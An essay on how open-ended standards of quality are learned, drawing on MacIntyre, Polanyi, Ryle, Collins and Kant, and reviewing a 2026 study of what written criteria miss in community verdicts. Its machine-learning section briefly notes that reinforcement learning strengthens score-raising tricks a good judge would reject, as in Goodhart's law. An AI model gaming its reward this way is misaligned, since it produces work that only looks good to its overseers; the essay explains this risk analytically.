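# Learning open-ended standards of excellence through apprenticeship and community judgment

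## What an open-ended standard of excellence is

An open-ended standard of excellence is a standard of quality that nobody can write down in full and that practitioners revise through their own work. Mathematicians judge proofs by such standards, as tailors do coats, novelists do novels and doctors do treatments. Typing skill, by contrast, can be measured by timing people and counting their errors, and a beginner can read the result as well as an expert can. Philosophers and education researchers have long asked how people acquire open-ended standards. The question is now a practical one in machine learning too, because engineers train AI systems on human judgments of quality in work that cannot be graded by simple measurements.

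Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Alasdair MacIntyre's example of portrait painting in Western Europe from the late Middle Ages to the eighteenth century, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from *After Virtue*. In medieval pictures of the saints, the face was an icon, and nobody asked whether a painted Saint Peter looked like the man himself. Then, in certain fifteenth-century Flemish and German paintings, the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth belong to a particular woman, real or imagined. Painters had begun to aim at resemblance. Rembrandt's portraits, as MacIntyre reads them, are naturalistic but are also icons, of a kind that nobody before him could have conceived. Between Giotto and Rembrandt, painters learned how to show a face at any age as the face its owner deserves.

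Painters changed what counted as a good portrait by trying to paint better ones. MacIntyre tells this history in a paragraph, without citing documents from workshops or patrons, and an art historian might give more weight to who was paying. He acknowledges that such histories include decline and that progress is seldom linear. His philosophical point requires only that standards sometimes change through practitioners' efforts to do better work.

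### MacIntyre's definition of a practice

MacIntyre calls portrait painting a practice, a technical term he defines in part as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity". He counts football, chess, architecture and farming as practices, but not throwing a football with skill, tic-tac-toe, bricklaying or planting turnips. He does not argue each case, but he mostly excludes single skills and includes the wider activities they serve. "Cooperative" covers more than teamwork, since a painter alone in a studio still stands in a relationship to other painters, including dead ones whose achievements brought the art to its present point.

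In MacIntyre's definition, people realise goods "internal" to a practice in the course of trying to meet its standards of excellence, which are "appropriate to, and partially definitive of," the activity. As a result, both their powers to do excellent work and their conceptions of what the work is for are "systematically extended".

Two of these phrases do most to explain how a standard can be open-ended. One is "partially definitive". Standards of excellence help to settle which activity a person is engaged in. Someone who arranges chess pieces into a pleasing pattern is not playing chess, even badly. A dealer's target of forty portraits a year is also a standard, but a painter could ignore it and still paint portraits. If standards of excellence wholly defined the activity, Rembrandt would have given up portraiture and started something new when he departed from them, and no standard could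 ever improve. Because they define the activity only partially, portrait painting can survive a change in its standards, and later painters can call the change an improvement in the same art. MacIntyre does not specify how much can change before the art becomes a different one.

MacIntyre's phrase "systematically extended" applies both to people's powers and to their conceptions of ends. A practice has no goal fixed for all time, he writes, because "the goals themselves are transmuted by the history of the activity." The history of painting is therefore more than a history of better techniques for reaching one fixed goal. A painter who finds a more durable pigment improves a technique, but one who gets viewers to want something new from a portrait changes the goal, and probably also changes what students should practise and which old faults still count as faults.

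Open-endedness comes in degrees, and some of MacIntyre's own examples fit this clause better than others. Farmers have changed their methods enormously but still aim to get food from land, while a medieval icon painter and a modern portraitist may hardly share an aim.

### Internal and external goods

MacIntyre explains internal goods by imagining a bright seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and promises to make winning difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason for playing, the child has no reason not to cheat and every reason to cheat if it will work. MacIntyre hopes the child will later discover what chess itself offers, which is a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive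 intensity. A child who cares about these would defeat only himself or herself by cheating.

Candy, money, prestige and status are external goods of chess. Their link to the game is a social accident, there are always other ways to get them, and when one person gains more of them, there is typically less for others. The internal goods of chess can be had only by playing chess or another game of that specific kind. People compete to excel, but the whole community gains when someone achieves an internal good. MacIntyre thinks the whole community of painters gained when Turner transformed the seascape, and cricketers gained when W. G. Grace changed the art of batting. He finds two kinds of internal good in painting. The first is excellence in both the portrait and the painter's performance in making it, and the second is the good of living a painter's life.

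*Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post about cheating, applies the distinction to students who use generative AI uncritically. They may well keep the credential without developing the judgment that the coursework was meant to teach.

MacIntyre gives two reasons for calling these goods "internal". The first is that people can specify them only in terms of the practice and with examples from it, which is why his own description of what chess offers sounds so vague. The second is that people can identify them only by taking part in the practice. He writes, "Those who lack the relevant experience are incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods." To judge the goods of painting, a person must have the competence either of a painter or of "someone willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach", so a critic who isn't a painter may still judge if she has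 learned from one.

### Why the learner must defer, and to what

According to MacIntyre, entering a practice means accepting the authority of its standards and the inadequacy of one's own performance by them. Newcomers to music must accept that they can't yet judge it correctly, or they will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets, let alone appreciate them. Similarly, newcomers to baseball will never learn to appreciate good pitching, or to pitch, unless they accept that others know better when to throw a fastball.

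A beginner's taste itself needs correcting. If she uses it to decide which corrections to accept, she will reject the ones she most needs, and she won't be able to tell from her experience that she has done so. MacIntyre concludes that judgments of quality inside a practice cannot just be reports of preference and that, contrary to the Latin proverb, tastes can be disputed.

Yet MacIntyre gives this authority to "the best standards realized so far", and he says that those standards are open to criticism. This creates a puzzle, because the learner must defer to a standard that good practitioners will later change. A beginner who finds Bartók's quartets ugly disagrees with the experienced listeners of the day, and so does a composer who has heard a possibility that Bartók missed. Anyone who grades the two by their agreement with current judgment will mark them both wrong. And if MacIntyre is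 right that nobody could previously have conceived Rembrandt's portraits, no amount of fidelity to past verdicts could have produced them.

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, MacIntyre says that practitioners first submit to the standards of a practice and criticize them afterwards. He adds that they need justice, courage and honesty, because they have to listen to what others tell them about their failings and give due weight to it. He doesn't say when a pupil has deferred for long enough, or how a teacher could tell an ignorant objection from a far-sighted one.

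### Miller's objection: some practices answer to outsiders

If only practitioners and their pupils can judge a practice, no outsider can tell whether it has gone wrong. The political theorist David Miller pressed MacIntyre on this in *Virtues and Practices* (1984), objecting that MacIntyre's theory of virtue overlooked the difference between self-contained and purposive practices. In a self-contained practice, such as a game, the whole point is to achieve the internal goods, while a purposive practice serves some end beyond itself. Miller argued that a defence of the virtues must appeal to the social purposes that practices serve rather than to their internal goods.

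Miller returned to the argument in 1994, with medicine as his favourite example, which Kvernbekk (2008) sets out at length in *Johnson, MacIntyre, and the Practice of Argumentation*. A surgeon may have remarkable skills and introduce efficient new procedures, but nobody praises him if far more of his patients die than is usual. Miller does not deny that medicine has internal goods, a long history and standards of excellence, but he argues that nobody can specify its internal goods without mentioning what medicine is for, and that people outside the profession may therefore review it in the light of that purpose. Kvernbekk also quotes the philosopher of education Richard Smith, who warns that a practice could come to resemble "an endlessly sophisticated tea-ritual" if its purpose is left out.

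MacIntyre, who lists medicine as a practice alongside chess and physics, replied in the same year with the example of a fishing crew. He argued that productive crafts can be practices, and that a crew's members can work for the goods of their common life as well as for the catch. *Why Business Cannot Be a Practice* (Beadle, 2008) likewise treats fishing as coherent and complex enough to meet MacIntyre's definition. But this reply shows that an outside purpose and internal goods can go together, which Miller had already granted. It doesn't answer his point about judges, since villagers who have never been to sea can still tell when the boats keep returning without fish.

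MacIntyre's remarks on teaching make his position harder to pin down. In a conversation with the philosopher Joseph Dunne, which both Kvernbekk and Beadle quote, he argued that teaching is not a practice because "All teaching is for the sake of something else". The same could be said of medicine. Perhaps the difference is that a mathematics teacher takes her goods from mathematics, while a doctor does not take hers from any other practice. But then serving a further end cannot be what disqualifies teaching.

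In a 2007 prologue to *After Virtue*, MacIntyre further conceded that his purely social account of the human good had been bound to be inadequate without a "metaphysical grounding", by which he meant an account of human nature. Bernacchio and Sinnicks, in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*, explain why he needed one. If traditional bankers value the internal goods of their practice and a critic replies that efficiency and growth matter more, the bankers cannot answer by appealing only to those goods. They have to show what their practice contributes to human life more broadly. On MacIntyre's later view, people learn through practices to stand back from their desires and weigh their reasons. Bernacchio and Sinnicks also argue that practitioners have grounds to listen even to outsiders who want the practice abolished. This view of who may judge is much closer to Miller's than to MacIntyre's in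 1981.

An outsider can check surgical work by counting deaths, and the count can show that something is badly wrong. But it does not show which decision was at fault, and it can make a surgeon who accepts patients others turn away look less skilled than they are. The goal can also vary, since doctors and patients do not always agree on whether a longer life or a more comfortable one is the better result.

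Most practices have a part that outsiders can check and a part that only people who have learned the practice can judge. An open-ended standard mostly concerns the second part. This division also differs from Miller's distinction between purposive and self-contained practices. Chess serves no end beyond itself, yet anyone with a rulebook can verify a checkmate. Software can verify every step of a formal proof, but a mathematician still needs other mathematicians to judge whether the theorem was worth proving. The novel is about the worst case for outsiders, since it has nothing like a death rate or a checkmate for them to check.

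### Recognise, perform, revise

MacIntyre defines a practice as a *human* activity, so by his definition a machine does not take part in one, whatever it produces. Whether a machine could enjoy an internal good is a separate question. We can set both issues aside and ask only what a learner can do, which leaves three things to test.

To *recognise* a standard is to judge work as practitioners do. A listener does this if she ranks two performances of a late Bartók quartet as experienced quartet players would, and can do the same for pieces she has not discussed with anyone. To *perform* is to produce work that practitioners judge good. A pitcher does this when he throws a fastball well, at a moment good pitchers agree was right. To *revise* is to follow changes in the standard or contribute to them. Turner contributed by changing what a seascape could be. A viewer who had learned to judge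 seascapes before Turner, and who came to see why his were good, revised more modestly by following that change.

A learner can have some of these abilities without the others. MacIntyre mentions lovers of good painting who do not paint, and they can recognise without performing. A learner might also recognise and perform flawlessly by today's standard without showing whether it could revise anything, because every item on today's examination has an accepted answer. Testing for revision requires either a long wait or a historical cutoff, such as teaching a learner only what people knew up to a certain year and then showing it what came next.

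### How machines learn from judgments

Applying these tests to a machine requires a few terms from machine learning. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Engineers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it computes a higher likelihood for the word that actually came next. To produce text, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats.

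That procedure favours what is usual in the training text, which may not be good. Developers therefore collect preference comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same request, such as two opening paragraphs for a short story, and marks the better one. The person need not give a reason, so the method suits standards that rest on tacit knowledge, which people show in their judgments but cannot fully put into words.

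Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so engineers use the comparisons to build a reward model, a second program that they adjust until it tends to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. It can score responses that no person has read. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the language model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

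The score carries the same risk as the candy in the chess lesson, because the procedure strengthens whatever raises the score, including tricks that a good judge would have marked down. A reward model is also limited to the judgments available when its comparisons were made. One fitted to the verdicts of a Flemish workshop in 1450 would contain a good deal of information about resemblance, but none of its comparisons would have involved anything like a Rembrandt.

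A learner, human or machine, might pick up an open-ended standard in four ways. It can imitate good work. It can produce its own work and have an expert correct it. It can participate in a community of practitioners, taking on a growing share of the real tasks. Or it can treat the community's verdict, as expressed in prizes, citations or votes, as the standard to meet. MacIntyre favors participation. In his last essay, quoted at length in *Learning Excellence* (Saint-Andre, 2025), he holds that people can learn what the standards of excellence are "only in and through such practices" as farm work, geometry and playing in string quartets. But he had earlier accepted a painter's willing pupil as a competent judge, and a pupil who never paints must rely almost entirely on pictures and what the painter says about them.

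## Why practitioners cannot fully state their standards

A painter probably cannot fully explain to a pupil the standard he uses to judge pictures. He may not know which details he relies on, and even if he could list them all, the pupil might not be able to use the list.

### Judging by cues outside one's attention

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why people cannot fully state what they know. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they recognise it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi generalised from such cases that "we can know more than we can tell". His explanation, which he had developed in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), distinguishes two kinds of awareness. People have *focal* awareness of what they attend to, such as the face, and *subsidiary* awareness of what they rely on to attend to it, such as the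 spacing of the eyes. They could notice some of these cues if they tried. Others, such as the contractions of their own eye muscles, affect what they see although they never experience them as contractions.

Suppose an experienced portraitist looks at a student's picture and sees from the mouth, the eyelids and the tilt of the head that the sitter is bored. On Polanyi's account, she cannot use the mouth as a cue while examining it as an object. If she gives it her whole attention, it becomes a streak of pink paint and stops meaning boredom. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* supports this view with Gestalt psychologists' finding that people see the parts of a whole differently from the same parts in isolation. An accurate description of the paint would therefore leave out how each part contributed to the picture as a whole, which is what she was relying on.

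She could look again afterwards and work out that the left eyelid was the cause. Teachers of painting do this every day, and Polanyi accepted that analysis can improve a skill if the person then goes back to attending to the whole. His argument explains why a judge cannot state her cues while using them, but it does not prove that a patient observer could never find them.

Polanyi also described a police method in which a witness builds a suspect's face by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. This reveals what the witness knows without her having to describe it, and preference comparisons work in much the same way. But a witness who has picked the right nose still can't say how she knew it. This makes apprenticeship useful to learners. According to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, a student who emulates a master picks up the tacit part of a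 skill far more effectively than one who relies on instruction.

### Why a full list of rules would not be enough

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it. If he happens to think of it, he may not see that it fits the position, or he may see that it fits but not know how to apply it.

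Ryle argued that an action can be intelligent without the person first considering a rule and then carrying it out. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing it well required first considering another rule, considering that rule well would require yet another, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

He makes the same point with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a statement that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still does not see it. The teacher can go on adding statements forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others, and another statement will not provide it.

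A defender of rules can answer that people often act on knowledge without thinking about it first, as when a driver brakes at a red light. If so, the regress never starts. This reply has some force against the claim that skill is never a kind of factual knowledge, and philosophers still disagree about how much Ryle proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he did deny that intelligence requires people to grasp truths or perform special inner acts, but his argument should not be recast as one about mental representations.

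In any case, the reply does not refute Ryle's chess example, because the opponent knows the maxims and still can't use them. Ryle grants that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he claims that stating the reasons does not give someone else the skill. A list of criteria for good portraits is useful only to a reader who can already tell, at least roughly, when a portrait meets them.

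### The laser that nobody could build from the literature

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) describes a real case, among physicists, like that of Ryle's imaginary chess player. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got such a laser to work above about half that pressure. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric") was cheap, and small enough that several could fit in a room. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins traced seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from.

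Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was growing. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Go-betweens did not help; scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

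The equations for the electrodes' curved shape did not show how closely a builder needed to follow them. One laboratory received them with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the first laboratory's misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

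In other cases the source did not have the missing information either. A scientist at Origin realised only from long experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. One of the physicists said he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

Collins limits his claims. He chose a new experimental field, where unstated knowledge was probably easier to observe than elsewhere, and he does not rule out that a laboratory could succeed from print alone. By the time he wrote, one journal article had given scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

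Anyone with a detector can tell whether the laser works, so the physicists could easily recognise success and struggled only to achieve it. Documents probably teach less well in fields such as portraiture, where learners must also acquire the standard of success.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Some of the physicists' silence was deliberate. Laboratories competed for grants and prestige, and scientists would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering what the visitor had not thought to ask. Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" put into formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. This definition covers both secrets and knowledge that nobody can express, although the two are different.

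In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words but has not been, because people are keeping it secret, don't realise that the other person lacks it, or haven't noticed that it matters. Most of the laser builders' difficulties seem to be of this kind. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can write equations for how a bicycle stays upright, but a rider cannot use them while trying to balance. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group and changes with it. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires this as well as balance, because a rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists and which gaps they will leave.

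A tailor has three kinds of knowledge that he might leave unstated. He may never mention how much cloth he leaves in a seam, because he assumes every apprentice knows. He can feel with his fingers when a thread is too tight. He also knows how closely a jacket can fit before it looks wrong at a funeral. That limit depends on what other people wear and will probably be different in thirty years.

An open-ended standard depends most on collective tacit knowledge, since a written account of it would go out of date even if it had once been complete. Collins argued in 1974 that such an account could not be complete, using the example of the letter x in algebra. An x usually means the same thing in chalk or ink, on Monday or Tuesday, but a capital X sometimes means something else, and x may have a different value in the next equation. Anyone who tries to write out all these understandings ends up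 with a list of every use of x so far, which does not determine what x will mean the next time it is used.

Collins holds that machines lack the socialisation through which people acquire collective tacit knowledge. But a group's judgments leave records, such as votes, prizes and rejections, and a machine can learn from those. Researchers can then ask how well written criteria account for the patterns in the records.

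### Measuring what written criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made the largest attempt so far to measure this. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of them, and defined 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. They used verdicts that communities had already given instead of paying people to compare texts. These verdicts were decisions by gatekeepers, such as the area chairs who accept or reject conference papers; selections by experts, such as prizes; and community votes, which include citations and "likes" as well as ballots.

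The total of 317 million overstates how much considered judgment the collection contains. About 219 million of the judgments are reactions to news organisations' tweets, and only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. The main comparisons use only the 28 tasks for which Spangher and colleagues had results from all the predictors they wanted to compare.

They built three predictors for each task:

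- The simplest uses only programs that compute something definite from a text. For software, a program can check whether a proposed change makes failing tests pass. For a story, it can check how the paragraphs are arranged.
- A richer predictor adds criteria written in ordinary language. A language model reads each text and scores it on statements such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", and a further model learns how to combine the scores.
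- The full model learns directly from texts and verdicts. Spangher and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and adjusted it until it predicted which texts had succeeded. They trained versions with and without the criterion scores and used whichever did better.

They call the difference in AUC between the programs and the written criteria the *verifiability gap*, and the difference in AUC between the written criteria and the full model the *articulability gap*. AUC, a standard measure of prediction, is how often a predictor gives a randomly chosen successful text a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives .5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

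Their clearest example is r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers vote on them. The written criteria reach an AUC of .665 and the full model reaches .792. Since guessing already earns .5, Spangher and colleagues subtract it from both before they divide:

(.665 − .5) / (.792 − .5) = .165 / .292 ≈ .57

The written criteria capture about 57% of what the full model can predict, and the other 43% is the articulability gap. These percentages don't cover the full model's own errors, and it still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. Nobody knows how much of that error comes from personal taste or chance and how much from a standard the model failed to learn.

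### How much of the gap survives correction

A full model can predict votes without learning anything about quality. If horror stories happen to attract more votes, it can learn to detect horror instead. Spangher and colleagues therefore searched for spurious features, which predict the verdict without measuring merit. For example, they tested whether a feature still predicted votes after they scrambled the words of each story, and they asked a language model whether each remaining feature was about the quality of the work.

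For the Reddit stories, Spangher and colleagues identified 70 such features and removed from the full model's score everything it shared with those features. This lowered the AUC from .792 to .737. The calculation then becomes .165 / .237, or about 70%, so the part that written criteria miss shrinks from 43% to 30%. Almost a third of the original gap may therefore have come from features they regard as irrelevant.

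They applied the same correction to 13 tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three. One was the Reddit stories, and another was predicting which academic papers would gather citations, where the full model's AUC fell from .884 to .773. The third involved public comments on proposed regulations, but the full model's lead there, .568 to .563, is too small to count.

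Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative because the correction is deliberately harsh. Longer stories may also be better, so removing everything connected with length can remove some of the quality too. They put more weight on a different check, which added the full model's score to a predictor that already had the written criteria and the spurious features. On the Reddit stories, this raised the AUC by .099, which is good evidence of a gap for fiction, but for several other tasks the gap could still be mostly spurious.

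The list of spurious features is also debatable. For stories, the strongest included short, staccato paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation, but a novelist might say that paragraphing is part of how a story is told. Spangher and colleagues had to decide what is irrelevant to good fiction before they could measure anything, and that decision takes the same kind of judgment they set out to measure.

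### Differences between domains and between judges

Written criteria capture at least 85% of what the full model can predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These are summary figures, and the share varies widely within each domain. Written criteria miss 8% to 26% across the mathematics tasks and 8% to 28% across the coding tasks.

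Stated standards in mathematics leave gaps because people judge answers on more than correctness. On the question-and-answer site Math Stack Exchange, programs that check formulas and proofs barely predict which answer the questioner will accept, with an AUC of .55 at most. Written criteria do better, at about .65. One of the best is that the argument should be brief, clear and seem inevitable, which a proof checker cannot test.

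Written criteria capture about 85% of what the full model can predict about votes on Reddit jokes. This surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be among the hardest domains to put into words. The most useful criteria include whether a joke misdirects the listener before a reveal and whether people would want to share it. Across the humour tasks, programs recover only 34% of what the written criteria capture, the lowest figure in any domain.

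Standards are also easiest to articulate when experts make the selection and hardest when a community votes, a difference that would rarely arise by chance across the 28 tasks (p = .011). In fiction, written criteria match the full model on expert "best of" lists but capture only 57% of what it predicts about readers' votes. The difference is slight in academia, where written criteria capture 64% of what the model predicts for paper prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

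This is not what we would expect from Polanyi's account, since experts should have the most refined judgment and therefore the most that they cannot put into words. Perhaps editors and prize juries have to defend their choices to one another, and so favor reasons they can state. The voters also differ. Researchers who cite papers do research themselves, but Reddit readers who vote on fiction may not write it, and MacIntyre would not call them competent judges just because they have read some. We may therefore learn little from a gap in their verdicts about what a novelist knows.

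Gaps also tended to be larger when more people were behind each verdict (a correlation of .46). Spangher and colleagues take this as evidence for collective tacit knowledge. It fits that idea, but tasks with many judges also differ from tasks with few in other ways. A large crowd may contain several groups with different tastes, and their combined verdict could be hard to describe even if each group's taste were simple. Spangher and colleagues tried to rule this out by building separate predictors for the subfields within eight tasks, and the gaps did not close. But separating a shared unstated standard from differences between people would require data on individual judges, which they had only for peer review.

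### The cost of choosing by written criteria

Because a difference in AUC does not directly show whether choices would change, Spangher and colleagues looked at cases where people had chosen among competing texts, such as several answers to one question. They used the written criteria and the full model separately to select one text from each group, then compared the selections with what people had chosen. *Selection regret* is the full model's success rate minus that of the written criteria. A regret of .10 means that the full model selects a text people had chosen in ten more groups out of every hundred.

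| Task | Selection regret | 95% interval | When the picks differ, how often the full model's pick won, against the criteria's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper citations | .171 | .125 to .216 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Paper acceptance | .109 | .078 to .140 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | .067 | .029 to .103 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers chosen for a spotlight | .065 | .020 to .109 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Votes on Reddit stories | .061 | .013 to .107 | 1.5 to 1 |

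These are five of the 16 tasks that allowed this comparison, and regret was positive in 13 of the 16. A small gap in AUC can still lead to large regret if the candidates are close. Accepted answers in mathematics have a smaller gap than votes on mathematics answers, but a larger regret. The row for paper acceptance needs caution because Spangher and colleagues found that spurious features could explain much of the full model's advantage there.

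They also looked at machine-written text, since developers increasingly train language models to score well on written criteria. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses using three language models and six sets of instructions, then added the responses that people had written. Both predictors ranked all the responses to each prompt. On average, the full model's top-ranked response stood at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response stood at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by the full model therefore loses less on the criteria's ranking than choosing by the criteria loses on the full model's.

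The pattern resembles Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. But the evidence is indirect. Nobody asked human readers which machine-written stories they preferred, so both rankings could be wrong. The full model could also use the criterion scores, so some of the asymmetry is unsurprising. Spangher and colleagues also only chose among finished texts, and did not train a language model on the written criteria to see whether its writing got worse.

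For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based predictor's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it had full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account without dialogue, which had full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22. Someone had evidently managed to write down criteria for voice, but the predictors disagreed about how much voice should count. A judge who knows every relevant criterion may still be unable to say how to weigh one against another.

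### Rival explanations

Unequal weights do not seem to explain the whole gap. If they did, a better way of combining the scores would close it. Spangher and colleagues tried several, including methods that let one criterion matter more when another is present, and none improved the predictions. They could also only partly reproduce the full model's scores from the criteria, with a correlation of .56. The part they could not reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap in the Reddit stories, so the necromancer example is probably not typical.

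Another possibility is that the search missed important criteria. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for the Reddit stories from .607 to .665, and the AUC was levelling off at about .668. To estimate what remained, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most of the proposals in the latest round repeat earlier ones, there is probably little left to find. The estimated AUC gain from the missing criteria is G × μ / (1 − μ), where G is the gain from the latest round and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. If a round added .004 and one proposal in five was new, the missing criteria would add about .001.

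This estimate depends on the search finding valuable criteria early, so a single rare and powerful criterion could make it wrong. Spangher and colleagues tested the method by stopping their searches early at 30 points and comparing the estimate with what happened next, and it held every time. This supports the estimate for the search they ran, but a different kind of search might find criteria that theirs never would.

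Better judges did not close the gap either. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal language model reading the same criteria would change the AUC by at most .031. That is much smaller than the gap in the Reddit stories, which is .127 before correction and .072 after it. But it is at least as large as the gap in some other tasks, such as predicting which public comments on regulations an agency would answer, where the gap is only .02 to .03.

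They also considered whether the full model had already been trained on the texts. In the five tasks with enough recent material, the gap was no larger for texts that could have been in Llama's original training data than for later texts.

Two people then read texts that scored high with the full model but not on the written criteria, and described what these texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist, or a new idea or approach. Adding what they noticed closed no more than .025 of the gap. They could name "novelty", but a judge can't tell from the word alone which stories are novel. That requires knowing what other people have written, which the full model had learned in training.

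### What "articulable" depends on

Spangher and colleagues define the articulability gap as whatever the full model predicts and the written criteria do not. They do not claim that this gap is tacit knowledge, and they argue by ruling out other explanations one at a time. They leave open whether the full model has learned what a skilled person knows or only something that predicts the same verdicts. They trained the full model once for each task, so some of the smaller gaps could change with retraining.

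The study's criteria came from automatic searches and from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. No novelist, editor or mathematician was asked to write criteria for the study. An experienced fiction editor might write better ones than either source provided. If so, part of the gap consists of things that practitioners can say but were not asked for, which Collins would call relational tacit knowledge.

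Ryle's chess player suggests an error in the opposite direction. A language model that scores a story for "micro-tension" must already be able to recognise it, and it acquired that ability from vast amounts of text, not from the criterion. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain the result for humour. People may find it hard to predict which jokes others will share, but a language model has been trained on enough text to make a fair guess, so it can use "shareability" as a criterion. Articulability therefore depends on both the words and the reader. With a less experienced reader, the same criteria would capture less and the gap would be wider.

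Wittgenstein and Kripke argued that a rule's wording alone can never settle how to apply it. Spangher and colleagues cite work by their co-author Daniel Ho in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, while adding more rules did not.

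## What a learner gets by imitating good work

A pupil who copies a master may learn rules that the master cannot state. Polanyi made this case for apprenticeship in a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. The apprentice watches the master, tries to do the same in her presence, and "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including some that the master does not know she follows.

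A tailor may always let the cloth settle for a moment before she cuts it, without ever noticing that she does. An apprentice who copies her whole routine will copy the pause too. He doesn't know which of her movements matter, so copying all of them is safest.

Polanyi concluded that the apprentice must surrender himself "to that extent uncritically" to imitation. If he copied only the steps whose point he understood, he would leave out the pause. MacIntyre asks beginners for much the same deference. But the apprentice also picks up the tailor's useless habits and mistakes, because he can't yet tell them from the rest. Polanyi added that a society must submit to tradition if it wants to preserve this kind of knowledge. That may explain how a standard survives from one generation to the next, but it doesn't explain how the standard improves, since painters who copied their teachers perfectly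 would still be painting icons.

### Kant on copying and following

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), the philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people must make judgments of taste for themselves. A young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful should not change his mind just because his friends and the public dislike it. He may come to agree with them on his own years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment. Yet Kant also thought teachers were right to recommend the ancient authors as models. These views seem to conflict, because taste learned from examples would not be independent.

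Kant answered with a comparison to mathematics. People in his day still regarded the ancient geometers as models of rigour and elegance, but nobody concluded that mathematical reasoning is only imitation. Earlier mathematicians helped later ones find the principles in themselves, and the later ones often found a better way. Kant called this *following* a predecessor rather than imitating him. A follower goes "to the same sources" as the predecessor and learns from him only how to use them.

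A pupil can imitate Rembrandt by copying his old faces in brown shadow or by studying faces as closely as he did. A pupil who studies faces this way may end up painting pale pictures of children in daylight, and most viewers would probably think at first that the copyist was the better student.

Kant returned to the distinction in his account of genius, which he defined as a talent for producing work that no definite rule could have generated. The work must be original, but because nonsense can be original too, it must also be exemplary, so that other people can use it as a standard for judging. Kant thought Newton could lay out every step from the elements of geometry to his discoveries, while Homer could not have said how his ideas came to him. Artists can therefore hand down their art only through their works. A pupil has to gather the rule from these works, which serve as a model "not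 for imitation, but for following".

Kant admitted that it is hard to explain how pupils learn from an artist's work. He suggested that the artist's ideas arouse similar ideas in a pupil with similar natural abilities. This explains which pupils will succeed, but hardly how they do it.

Kant also drew the line between art and science too sharply. He claimed that the greatest scientific inventor differs only in degree from a hard-working apprentice, because anyone can learn what Newton set down. But a reader can check every step of Newton's argument without learning which problem to attack next. Mathematicians make that choice by an open-ended standard, and Kant's own example of the geometers suggests that they, like artists, can follow a predecessor without copying him.

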